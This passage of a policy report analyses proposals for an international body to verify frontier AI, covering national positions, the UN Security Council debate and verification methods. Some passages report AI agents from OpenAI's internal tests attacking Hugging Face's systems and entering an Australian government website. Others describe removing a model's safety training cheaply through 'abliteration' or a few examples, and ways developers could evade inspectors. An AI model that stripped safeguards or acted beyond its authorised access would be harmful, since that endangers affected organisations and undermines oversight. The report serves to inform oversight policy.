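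The possible "cooperation mechanism" is also much narrower than the institution in the September call. The phrase appears in a passage about reporting incidents, so it most naturally refers to a channel for passing on warnings. The signatories promised only to recognise the value of exploring whether such a mechanism would help. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain had endorsed the stronger September wording by then. They cited the call in the declaration, so they had not abandoned it. The most likely explanation for the weaker wording is that they could not get Britain, Japan and nine companies to sign the same request, though the published text doesn't show who objected to what.

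In other places the declaration is stronger than the call. The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation by third parties. This applies throughout a model's life, not only just before release. But developers can comply only with standards that exist, and the signatories did not promise to pass any by a particular date. The commitment also fits poorly with developers' looser promise on evaluation a few lines later, so a company could cite whichever passage suited it.

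The companies' promise on shutdown covers training and internal use, which fills a gap left by the September call's focus on testing before deployment. The promise is limited for models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Developers also acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Someone could therefore strip the safeguards from a downloadable model after an evaluator has found it safe.

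Governments promised secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers. This may be the declaration's most useful commitment for a state without inspectors, because an employee can report a danger without the company's permission. But its reach is uncertain, because most frontier developers' staff work in the United States, whose government did not sign, and Norway or Japan can do little to protect an engineer in California from being fired.

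The declaration sets no penalty for breaking these promises. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked any means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. That criticism is fair if the declaration was supposed to create oversight, but less so if the aim was to get OpenAI and Anthropic to make written promises that a regulator could later turn into law.

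### Japan and South Korea

Japan's main contribution is the Hiroshima process, in which companies publish their answers to a questionnaire about how they manage risks. Japan started the process during its G7 presidency in 2023 and was still recommending it to other countries in Geneva in July 2026.

A shared questionnaire lets companies answer the same questions for many governments, and countries with no testing laboratory can compare the answers. It also requires no new treaty, and no country has to admit foreign inspectors. These advantages may explain why about 70 countries and regions have endorsed the Hiroshima principles, compared with the 26 countries that had joined the September call by 25 September. However, nobody outside the company confirms the answers.

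By signing the Paris declaration, Japan accepted, at least on paper, the need for more than company reports. It joined the others in calling for urgent results on verification and a commitment to third-party evaluation. The signatories also cited the Hiroshima process first among the earlier efforts they were building on, so Japan could treat the declaration as an extension of its own project. Its signature is the best recent evidence of its position. It suggests that Japan favors stronger checks within existing arrangements, but doesn't show whether Japan would support or oppose a separate agency.

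South Korea's approach grew out of the summit it hosted in Seoul in May 2024. There, sixteen companies promised to set their own risk thresholds, and ten governments and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. That agreement led to an international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. South Korea opened its own institute that month.

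The network's purpose is to help institutes measure models in the same way. The Paris declaration uses its newer name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The signatories wrote that such networks could make test methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". This matters because if two institutes reach different conclusions about the same model, a developer can cite the more favourable one, and neither government can easily defend restricting the model.

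The network still gives its members no right to obtain a model. In its first joint exercise, testers from Britain, Singapore and the United States compared results on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download. That model suited a comparison of methods, but the testers would have needed the company's agreement to test an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

South Korea signed neither the original September call nor the Paris declaration. Its absence from the declaration is harder to interpret than Japan's presence, because the text drew partly on commitments that companies had made in Seoul. This is not enough evidence to count South Korea as an opponent. Since 2024 it has been willing to host negotiations and build testing capacity, but it has not committed itself to a new international body. It has gone further at home, with a national AI law.

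### India and Brazil

In July 2025 India and Brazil joined a statement on AI by the leaders of BRICS, a group that also includes China and Russia. The leaders wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance and stressed national sovereignty, development and fair access for poorer countries. A country that fears missing out on AI could see an inspectorate as another way for rich states to control who may build it. The BRICS leaders' priorities are compatible with a UN agency, but they make a club of wealthy governments much less attractive.

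India put these priorities into practice at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where the declaration relied on voluntary measures and a shared collection of testing tools. Such tools help a government that has engineers but little experience of testing AI, and they can help local companies show that their products are safe. A government with these aims probably needs access to powerful models and the computers that run them more urgently than access to an American company's safety records.

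India's nuclear history gives reason to expect that it would be suspicious of a two-tier system. It has never joined the NPT, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while the rest must give them up. An AI treaty that let the United States and China continue frontier development while inspectors policed newcomers would invite the same complaint. The September call does not propose such a treaty, and its signatories said oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. But they left the terms of any institution open, so India could not know in advance which tier it would be in.

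Brazil stated its view more directly in Geneva in July, when it supported independent auditing but defended every state's right to its own regulatory regime. A Brazilian regulator could require an audit of a system sold in Brazil. An international agency with authority over Brazilian developers would be harder to reconcile with Brazil's position, unless Brazil had helped write the agency's rules and other states accepted the same duties.

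Brazil's approach to nuclear inspection suggests that its main objection to AI inspection might be unequal obligations rather than inspection itself. Brazil has not adopted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, but in 1991 it set up a joint inspection agency with Argentina, its former nuclear rival. Inspectors from each country check the other's sensitive sites on equal terms, alongside the IAEA. A similar arrangement for AI would be difficult to build because Brazil has no frontier laboratory to open to the United States or China in exchange.

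Neither India nor Brazil is on the Paris list, where Bahrain and Sierra Leone were the only signatories from outside Europe, Canada and Japan. The declaration calls for AI to be "widely available to all" and for evaluation results to reach every region, but it includes no commitment to supply models or computing power. Macron's platform for democratic powers could present both countries with a similar problem if its founders agree on the standards before inviting others. India and Brazil would have more influence over the Manchester Compact because, as full members of the G20, they could withhold their agreement.

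### Can standards and institutes do the job?

There is a good case for starting with standards and institutes. An inspection agency founded now would have few agreed rules to check and would have to rely on tests that experts do not fully trust. The AI Security Institute's warning about current safety methods applies to inspectors too. If a treaty fixed a poor test in law, companies might design their models to pass it. Governments would then have to renegotiate the treaty to change the test, whereas an institute can drop a bad test within weeks.

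The gradual route also lets countries benefit before the United States and China agree to anything. Britain can train testers from other countries. Members of the network can learn why their results differ. Companies can start reporting incidents, and a government that discovers a serious problem can warn others. Each step would also make a future agency more competent. The IAEA relied on measurement techniques and trained staff that took decades to develop.

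Developers may also share more under a voluntary arrangement than a first treaty could get from them. An engineer discussing a fault with a trusted institute may volunteer information that a company lawyer would withhold from an inspector. This is a reason for continuing voluntary cooperation even if governments later acquire legal powers.

But companies have less reason to cooperate when outsiders most need information. A company with reassuring results has good reason to invite evaluators, but one that has just discovered a dangerous ability, or is racing a competitor, has more reason to delay. A Chatham House report on crisis cooperation (2026) found that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures, and recommended more trusted channels for sharing that data with governments. Such channels would help, but companies would still choose what to share.

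Better standards do not force developers to run tests or disclose their models. Suppose the AI Security Institute publishes an excellent test for loss of control and every member of the network adopts it. A developer that declines to run the test, or runs it on a weaker version of its model, has broken no law unless some government has made the test compulsory. The network can compare the results it receives, but it cannot tell whether the company has a more worrying model that nobody outside has seen.

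This matters more as companies use AI to build AI. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the day Burnham addressed MPs, explains that AI agents already write code, run experiments and in some projects propose their own ideas, though people still set the priorities. More capable systems could do more of the research, which could produce still more capable systems. The institute is uncertain how far or fast this will go, but warns that progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities and develop safeguards. Much of this progress would happen inside companies before they released anything, when outside evaluators have the least access.

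The timetable is also a weakness. Burnham's target for the compact is almost a year away, and countries would still need national laws to make the agreed standard compulsory. A government could shorten the wait by putting the third guardrail into law now, requiring developers to admit qualified evaluators, and updating the technical tests as methods improve. Britain has so far chosen to seek agreement first, although it is unusually well placed to legislate now because it has an experienced institute and Google DeepMind's main laboratory is on its territory.

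## What do the United States, China and Russia say about such a body?

Most of what an AI inspectorate would want to examine is in the United States and China, and neither has to admit inspectors. Russia has far less frontier AI to inspect, but like the other two it can veto resolutions of the UN Security Council. Other countries could still found an agency by treaty, as governments did with the IAEA, or through the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The veto would matter if a state turned inspectors away and the agency wanted the Security Council to order that state to comply.

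All three countries spoke on the subject at the Council's meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, two days after the launch of the September call. The United States opposed any move toward global governance, and Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls. China supported international governance, but press accounts of its speech do not mention inspectors.

### Why France called the meeting

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, says in Puel (2026), *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*, that models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused serious accidents over the summer, although both companies had promised to secure their models better. He adds that it would be naive to think governments know about every incident. This is close to an argument for verification, since a government that hears about incidents only from developers cannot tell how many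 it has missed.

France also had to justify bringing the subject to the Council, whose job is international peace and security. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, agreed that technology affecting war and sovereignty was "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). This matters because the Council, if it finds a threat to peace, can impose duties on a state that has not agreed to them, which no AI treaty could do.

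Barrot chaired the meeting and urged governments to write common rules within the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report by 尚 and 谭 (2026). The report does not specify whether he wanted the mechanism to include inspectors.

### The American refusal

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States. The Center on International Cooperation quotes his warning that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". 尚 and 谭 report that he also said rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause.

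The first remark applies to the September call, which is an example of the drift that worried him. Governments would begin by discussing common standards, then explore an institution, and might end up with one that could check American companies. The second remark does not apply, because the call's signatories had not asked for a pause.

Kratsios had taken the same position in the Council a year earlier, saying the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", as Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. The United States therefore held this position before the call and the summer's incidents, and the incidents did not change it.

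The change of president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump may have mattered more. In December 2024, a month before Trump returned to office, the United States convened the Security Council's second formal meeting on AI, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The Biden administration had not offered to admit international inspectors either, but it had been willing to discuss AI in the Council.

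Trump had rejected a "globalist scheme" in his own speech to the General Assembly the day before Kratsios spoke. He thought AI could be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and wanted governments to encourage its use. He also said it should be called "super intelligence" because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. According to AAP News, he had previously called concerns about AI a hoax and argued that limiting its growth would make America lose ground to China.

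That last argument is stronger against a limit that only American companies would obey than against one on both countries, provided that verification let each check on the other. Trump could still object that the United States is ahead and would have more to lose from a shared limit, or that inspectors might carry American secrets to China. Something like the IAEA's managed access could ease the worry about secrets, but no inspectorate could remove the objection about losing a lead.

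### What China supports

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position. He warned against major powers using their dominance in AI to pursue "digital hegemony" and said AI should remain "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International. China also called for more cooperation on open-source AI and wanted public regulation and oversight of technology companies. 尚 and 谭 report that Fu asked countries to give development and security equal weight.

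"Public regulation and oversight" could describe an international inspectorate, but it also describes what China already does at home. A government that regulates its companies strictly may still refuse to let foreigners inspect them. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) notes that Beijing has imposed rules on algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content. Zhang's *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (2026) reports that on 14 September Chinese authorities also released a third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates their classification of risks and recommends countermeasures.

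Open-source cooperation has a similar limit. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, anyone can test the finished model, which is more than most American developers allow. But outsiders learn little about how the company trained it, what its staff found in their own tests, or what stronger models it has not released.

The offer is still attractive to countries without frontier developers. Reuters reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Council his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. A middle power that wants AI it can run and adapt on its own may care more about having such a model than about the right to inspect a laboratory.

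In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also announced plans for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. Chinese officials said it would promote joint innovation, share AI's benefits more fairly and improve the coordination of governance, but they did not mention a right to inspect developers. Unless its members agree to add that right, the organisation would compete for members and attention with the institution proposed in the September call, but would not carry out inspections.

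American opposition makes it easy for China to support global governance, because while the United States refuses to discuss an inspectorate, China does not have to say whether inspectors could visit DeepSeek. A better test of China's position would be a specific proposal that it had to accept or reject, such as joint inspection of one Chinese and one American data centre.

### Russia and national control

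Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks of AI depended first on keeping its functions under human control, and that each state should decide on those controls for itself. He wanted international dialogue to be inclusive, consensus-based and between governments, according to 尚 and 谭. This is milder in tone than Russia's refusal in 2023 but similar in substance.

The demands for consensus and national control are the obstacles to an inspection agency. Consensus would let any one participant block a proposal, and if each state sets its own controls, an inspector has no common rule to apply. The demand for an intergovernmental process does not by itself rule out an agency, since the IAEA is intergovernmental too.

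Russia and the United States reach much the same conclusion for different reasons. Kratsios objected to global governance partly to keep American companies moving fast, while Russia's argument was about sovereignty. Middle powers would therefore have to offer each country something different to win it over. A promise not to slow development might interest the United States, but it would not address Russia's objection.

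### What the elected members said

Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, three of the Council's ten elected members, had signed the September call. France endorsed it on the day of the meeting, so at least four of the fifteen members supported exploring an institution that could enable verification. That is well short of the nine votes a resolution needs, and any permanent member could still veto a resolution that got nine.

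Neither The News International nor the two Xinhua reports quote Bahrain, Denmark or Latvia at all, so those countries' signatures are still the best evidence of their views. Bahrain's crown prince returned to AI governance in November, at a remote meeting on AI and security. He called for a unified international framework to regulate, govern and develop AI, according to the headline of Akhbar Al-Khaleej's *ولي العهد رئيس الوزراء يدعو إلى بلورة إطار دولي موحد* (2026). Governments could agree on such a framework with or without a body to verify compliance.

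Liberia, which was not an original signatory of the call, was more cautious. Brown said the Council should not wait for a total collapse before organising collective defences, but warned against both too much regulation and too little.

### What the companies proposed

Altman, Amodei, Delangue and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, briefed the Council before governments spoke. The table draws on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and, for licensing, on Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

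| Briefer | Main proposals | What outsiders would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Licences for frontier AI; a common definition of incidents and a shared way to report them | An authority that could refuse a licence |
| Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reports; secure channels for warnings | Comparable results and earlier warnings |
| Amodei | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; evaluation and verification systems; common tests; notice of incidents that matter for global security | A way for states to assess models and verify commitments |
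| Delangue | Mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the complete records of what an agent did; more open-source tools | Evidence to study after an incident |

Amodei came closest to asking for verification in the full sense because, unlike the September call's signatories, he specified that states should be able to verify commitments. But in its summary, Xinhua does not say whether governments or companies would make these commitments, or whether a developer could refuse to take part.

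Altman asked for less than he had in 2023, when he wanted an authority with powers of inspection. According to Xinhua, his proposals to the Council would help governments measure risks and learn about incidents, but they do not include an inspector. He also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be kept safe, though he did not say who would judge that evidence.

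Delangue's proposal was narrower but would give investigators the most evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed the July attack on its systems and counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days, according to Stanciuc. Hugging Face could record what happened on its own systems, but only OpenAI had the complete traces. Requiring developers to share such traces would let others check their accounts of an incident, but it would not reveal incidents they had hidden.

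These views come from companies that an agency would inspect or regulate. They may be sincere, but the companies have their own reasons to prefer some rules over others. International standards could bind a company's competitors as well as the company that proposes them, and large developers can afford testing more easily than small ones. OpenAI and Anthropic could do part of this without a treaty by inviting evaluators from several countries to examine their models on the same terms.

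Bengio challenged the companies' account of why they need governments. "The race is not a law of nature", he said, and he argued that the companies could slow down if they chose. If he is right, they are asking governments for permission to do something they could already do. The companies would answer that a developer that slows down alone falls behind those that don't. Verification would help with that problem because each developer could see whether the others had kept to a common limit.

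Two leading American developers discussed their failures before the Council and offered some form of outside checking, but no Chinese developer spoke. Zhang had reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot were expected to brief the Council, though neither is among the four briefers in Xinhua's account.

### The US–China deal on AI incidents

Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Washington the day after the Council session. In its review of the week, the Center on International Cooperation refers to "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". The Center treats the deal as separate from the coalitions of like-minded states and from the UN's processes, but thinks the three might eventually converge.

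Trump's government was willing to make a deal about AI with its main rival, which suggests that it objects to bodies with authority over the United States and not to every international agreement. The deal also fits an old pattern in arms control, in which two rivals give each other information they would not give to an agency open to everyone.

A deal on incidents could range from a telephone line to a duty to hand over technical evidence. Its value depends on how it defines an incident, how quickly each side must report one, and whether either side can question the other's account. If neither side can, the governments could use the deal to notify each other of incidents but not to verify anything. None of these terms is clear from the Center's description, nor is it clear whether third countries would receive anything.

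Whether warnings also reach third countries matters a great deal to middle powers. Reuters reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June. A promise by Washington to warn Beijing would have helped Australia only if one of them had also been required, or had chosen, to pass the warning on. Middle powers would need either a clause that extends warnings to any affected state or a separate agreement with Washington.

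If the two governments agreed on what counts as an incident, they would complete part of the work that Bengio and Amodei wanted done internationally. Other countries could benefit indirectly by adopting the definition, but the two leading powers would have written it to suit themselves.

### Should middle powers start without them?

After Trump's speech, Albanese still thought a coalition of countries could put protections in place, AAP News reported. It is harder to say whether such a coalition should go as far as founding an agency.

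Founding an agency without the leading states would be legally simple. The IAEA's Statute, for example, was to take effect once eighteen states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, so the agency could legally have started without either superpower.

Such a body could write test standards, agree on what counts as an incident and train evaluators. It could also carry out inspections, since Britain hosts Google DeepMind's main laboratory, France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere. Inspectors could learn at those companies how to examine a developer without leaking its secrets, which would answer one of the most reasonable objections to inspection in the United States and China. If a later American government were more willing, it could join an agency with several years of experience.

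Most of the danger the signatories described comes from places the inspectors could not enter. Amodei told the Council that no leader, company or nation could manage AI alone, and a coalition that includes neither leading power has much the same problem. Its members would inspect their own developers but not American and Chinese competitors. Mistral or Cohere might fairly ask why they should bear that burden when others build more capable models. The public might also wrongly assume that an agency with "verification" in its mandate had checked the most powerful models.

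If middle powers founded an agency without the United States and China, those two countries might become less likely to join. If they did so over American objections, the United States could treat it as a hostile act. If China then joined and the United States did not, American officials could more easily describe the project as Chinese. Middle powers could reduce but not remove that risk by offering both countries the same terms of entry from the start.

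The organisation that prepares for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a closer precedent than the IAEA. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. The organisation has still built a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions, and both countries host some of them. But it cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect.

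This precedent supports founding a body early, because the network is useful and its staff have become expert. It also suggests that a competent institution is not enough to bring the leading powers into full membership, which has not happened in three decades. An AI agency would have the further disadvantage that it could not detect a dangerous result in a company's private tests from a distance, the way seismic stations can detect an explosion on another continent.

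## Could inspectors check anything that matters about frontier AI?

Inspectors could already count the chips in a data centre and question the people who work there, but if the owner was determined to deceive them, they could not yet be confident about what the chips had computed. Nobody has a test that proves a powerful model is safe. The usefulness of an inspection would depend heavily on which rule governments asked inspectors to check compliance with.

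### Turning an aim into a rule

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than twenty methods of checking large-scale AI work. They found that much of the job is the same whatever the rule. Inspectors must establish which models, data and code a developer used, then test them. But governments must first write a rule about something measurable.

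A limit on training computation looks like the easiest rule to check, because it is a number. The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic). To apply such a limit, governments have to decide whether to count only the main training run or also later training, failed attempts and the computation used to produce training data. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU, American and British approaches have all relied on developers' own figures, and none has its own technical means of checking them.

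A duty to test before release needs to specify which tests the developer must run, who observes them, and whether "release" includes giving the model to the company's own engineers. It also needs to cover what happens after an alarming result, since a developer could get one and still satisfy a bare duty to test. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a developer whose model poses an unmanageable risk would have to address the risk, and confirm with further tests that it had done so, before deploying the model on a large scale. An inspector would then have to establish that the developer deployed the same model it tested.

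To check incident reporting, an inspector needs a definition of an incident, a deadline and a recipient. Hatz describes a proposal, drawn from practice in nuclear power and aviation, that developers decide in advance which events count as reportable. An inspector can easily check whether a report arrived on time. Finding an unreported incident is much harder and usually requires the developer's internal logs or an employee willing to talk.

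A company could obey any of these rules and still build something dangerous. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to show that a limit or test was closely related to the risk.

They divide the inspector's work into four checks:

- Developers' declarations of what they did are true.
- The declared work complies with the rules.
- Known data centres are not doing large amounts of undeclared work.
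- There are no large undeclared data centres.

A developer can cheat by exploiting a single weak check, so the system is roughly as strong as the weakest of the four checks. The IAEA learned this from Iraq's undeclared nuclear sites.

### Finding the chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the equipment for producing them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the narrowest points in the supply chain: TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Two of the three memory companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean. Middle powers would therefore have real influence over a system that tracked chips, though they lack it over most other kinds of verification.

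To build a chip registry, an inspectorate would record each chip at the factory, track it through packaging and sale to a data centre, and inspect random samples in person to confirm that the chips were where their owners said. The registry would show who held how much computing power, but not what they did with it.

The main gap is the chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Smuggling adds to the problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American authorities broke it up.

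Inspectors can begin checking data centres without new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit a site, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed. Inspectors could also check a building's design during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

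Remote visits might be easier for a host state to accept. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers video inspections and live tours in which an auditor directs the camera, and rates both as relatively established. These checks are meant to confirm that exported chips have not gone to forbidden buyers, but they could also serve as a trial for a later treaty. Exporters can make such tours a condition of sale, whereas an international agency would have to negotiate for them.

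### Finding out what the chips are doing

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already record for billing which chips a customer used and for how long, how the chips were connected and how much power they drew. Ansari rates these records as ready for inspectors to use today. But the records do not cover companies that train models in their own data centres, and one provider's records do not show what a customer rented from another.

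Electricity use gives a rougher picture. Training draws a lot of power steadily for weeks or months, but so does a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often inspectors would mistake one for the other. Adding data on network traffic and chip activity helps a great deal. Researchers have used such data to identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. The operators in that work were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the method against one trying to disguise the training.

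Inspectors could also attach sensors inside the data centre and account for its computation, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. They would estimate the chips' total computation from measurements such as power use, then subtract what the operator had declared.

Unaccounted-for computation = estimated total − declared computation

A small undeclared job could fall within the estimate's margin of error. Network monitoring would add detail. Devices placed between the chips would log a random sample of the data passing through, and analysts would compare the sample with the declared job. According to Baker and colleagues, the strongest version would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips, while devices placed further away would pick up less. Researchers are still working on the basic designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*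 (2026), for example, addresses how to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips without a processor that both sides would have to trust.

Inspectors can also use training records to check how a model was made. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data and code. The inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for those intervals on computers that both sides trust, and compares the results. A close match is evidence that the declared training produced this model, but the check can't show whether the developer also trained other models. Researchers are still looking for reliable ways to detect records fabricated to pass the check.

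The most complete information would come from the chips. Companies could build chips that run only approved system software and sign a record of each job with a secret key, so that an inspector could tell who produced the record and whether anyone had altered it. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, already counts its own operations, but NVIDIA designed the counters to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need eighteen months to four years to develop a secure system, and another four years to get it into wide enough use. Insecure chips could be replaced sooner, but Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a separate guard processor that could be fitted to existing chips. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

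Ansari assessed twenty hardware methods and concluded that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. This favours blunt rules over subtle ones, because it is much easier to confirm that a data centre is off than that it is doing only permitted work. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville), who writes as a non-expert, suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let operators turn the data centres back on.

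### Testing models and talking to staff

None of these methods measures how dangerous a model is. To do that, evaluators have to test the model itself, for example by checking whether it can help design a weapon or break into a computer system. In supervised testing, an inspector would either run agreed tests or watch the developer run them, and would confirm that nobody had swapped the model for a less dangerous one. Government institutes already test frontier models by agreement with developers, so the practical methods are fairly well developed.

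The science for inspecting AI is much weaker than the science for inspecting nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear arms control, where experts can take physical measurements and compare them with objective standards. AI has no comparable method of detecting a harmful outcome before it happens. Testing can show that a model is capable of something dangerous, but a test that finds no danger shows only that the testers did not find any with the questions and time they had.

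OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the American companies involved in a plan for AI laboratories to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Trump and technology executives included independent audits in the accord they agreed in September, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The audits could build useful expertise, but the accord is voluntary and the companies will hire their own auditors.

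Staff may know about a violation that no test or sensor would reveal. Building a frontier model takes many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. Inspectors could interview employees privately and look for inconsistencies. Governments could also protect and reward those who come forward. Baker and colleagues consider these methods simple and ready to use but cannot say how well they would work, because a violator could confine the secret to a small, loyal group. That will become easier as AI takes over more of the research.

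Inspectors could also learn of violations from intelligence agencies, as the IAEA often has. A middle power with a small intelligence service might rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to catch the other. But the middle power would have little protection if the two decided to overlook each other's violations.

The table shows what access each method needs and how close it is to being used. It draws on Baker and colleagues, Ansari, and Scher and Thiergart.

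| Method | Access needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Records from makers, sellers and owners; spot checks | Feasible for new chips; incomplete for those already sold |
| Data-centre inspection | Entry to the site, or a live video tour | Ready wherever the host agrees |
| Power monitoring | Electricity records, or sensors on site | Ready for finding large sites; weak at identifying the work |
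| Network monitoring | Devices inside the data centre | In research and design |
| Checks of training records | Billing records; for repeat runs, the saved models, data and code | Billing records ready; repeat runs still in research |
| Hardware-based reporting | Cooperation from chip makers and secure chips in data centres | Years of development, then years to spread |
| Supervised model testing | The model itself | In use by consent; the tests are immature |
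| Interviews and whistleblowing | Private contact with staff, and legal protection for them | Ready; effectiveness uncertain |

### How visible is a large training run?

A short calculation shows why so many proposals focus on large training runs. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice, at about 40 percent of its maximum speed.

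10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

The developer could finish in 100 days with about 29,000 chips, or fewer if the chips were newer. NVIDIA's B200 has a maximum speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the same precision. At 40 percent of that speed, the job would take about 1.3 million chip-days, or 13,000 chips for 100 days.

Either number of chips is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so 29,000 would draw nearly 30. The 13,000 newer chips would also need more than 10 megawatts, because each uses about a kilowatt. This power turns into heat, and the cooling equipment needed to remove it looks out of place on such a small building. In one analysis of satellite images, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller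 ones. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which is a manageable list for inspectors to start from.

Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on that single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But they cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Chips at several sites can work together on one training run, so an inspector who looks only for very large buildings could miss the run.

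The next table repeats the calculation for other limits that appear in laws and proposals. The power figures assume one kilowatt for each H100.

| Operations in the run | H100s needed for 100 days | B200s needed for 100 days | Power with H100s | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 130 | 0.3 megawatts | Ban in a 2025 draft treaty |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 1,300 | 3 megawatts | Extra duties under the EU's AI Act |
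| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 13,000 | 29 megawatts | Common threshold for extra scrutiny in 2024 |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 130,000 | 290 megawatts | Ban in two 2025 proposals |

A developer could thus exceed the EU's threshold at a site too small for satellites to identify reliably. The 2025 draft treaty proposes a much lower limit and does not rely on satellites. It would gather chips into monitored facilities and start monitoring at a computing capacity equal to just 16 H100s. This would be far more intrusive than checking a few hundred large data centres and would affect many more countries.

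Inspectors would find it harder to detect the training that developers do after a model's main training run. This later training can change what the model is able or willing to do at a small fraction of the original cost. The draft treaty would cap it at 10²³ operations, which 29 H100 chips could perform in 100 days. Removing a model's safeguards takes even less computing. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a commercial model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents, which electricity monitoring would not detect.

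Internal use is also hard to detect, because a data centre serving a company's own researchers looks much like one serving customers from the outside. To check internal use, inspectors would need to know that the model's weights had stayed in particular data centres, and monitor those centres closely. A rule that covered only large training runs and public releases might not have covered the agents from OpenAI's internal tests that attacked Hugging Face in July.

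Any limit based on computation weakens as researchers find ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Governments must then lower the limit, and inspectors must find smaller and more numerous sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail. The draft treaty would therefore restrict some AI research as well as chips, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might check compliance. Policing research would be much more intrusive than counting chips, because inspectors would have to find out what scientists were working on.

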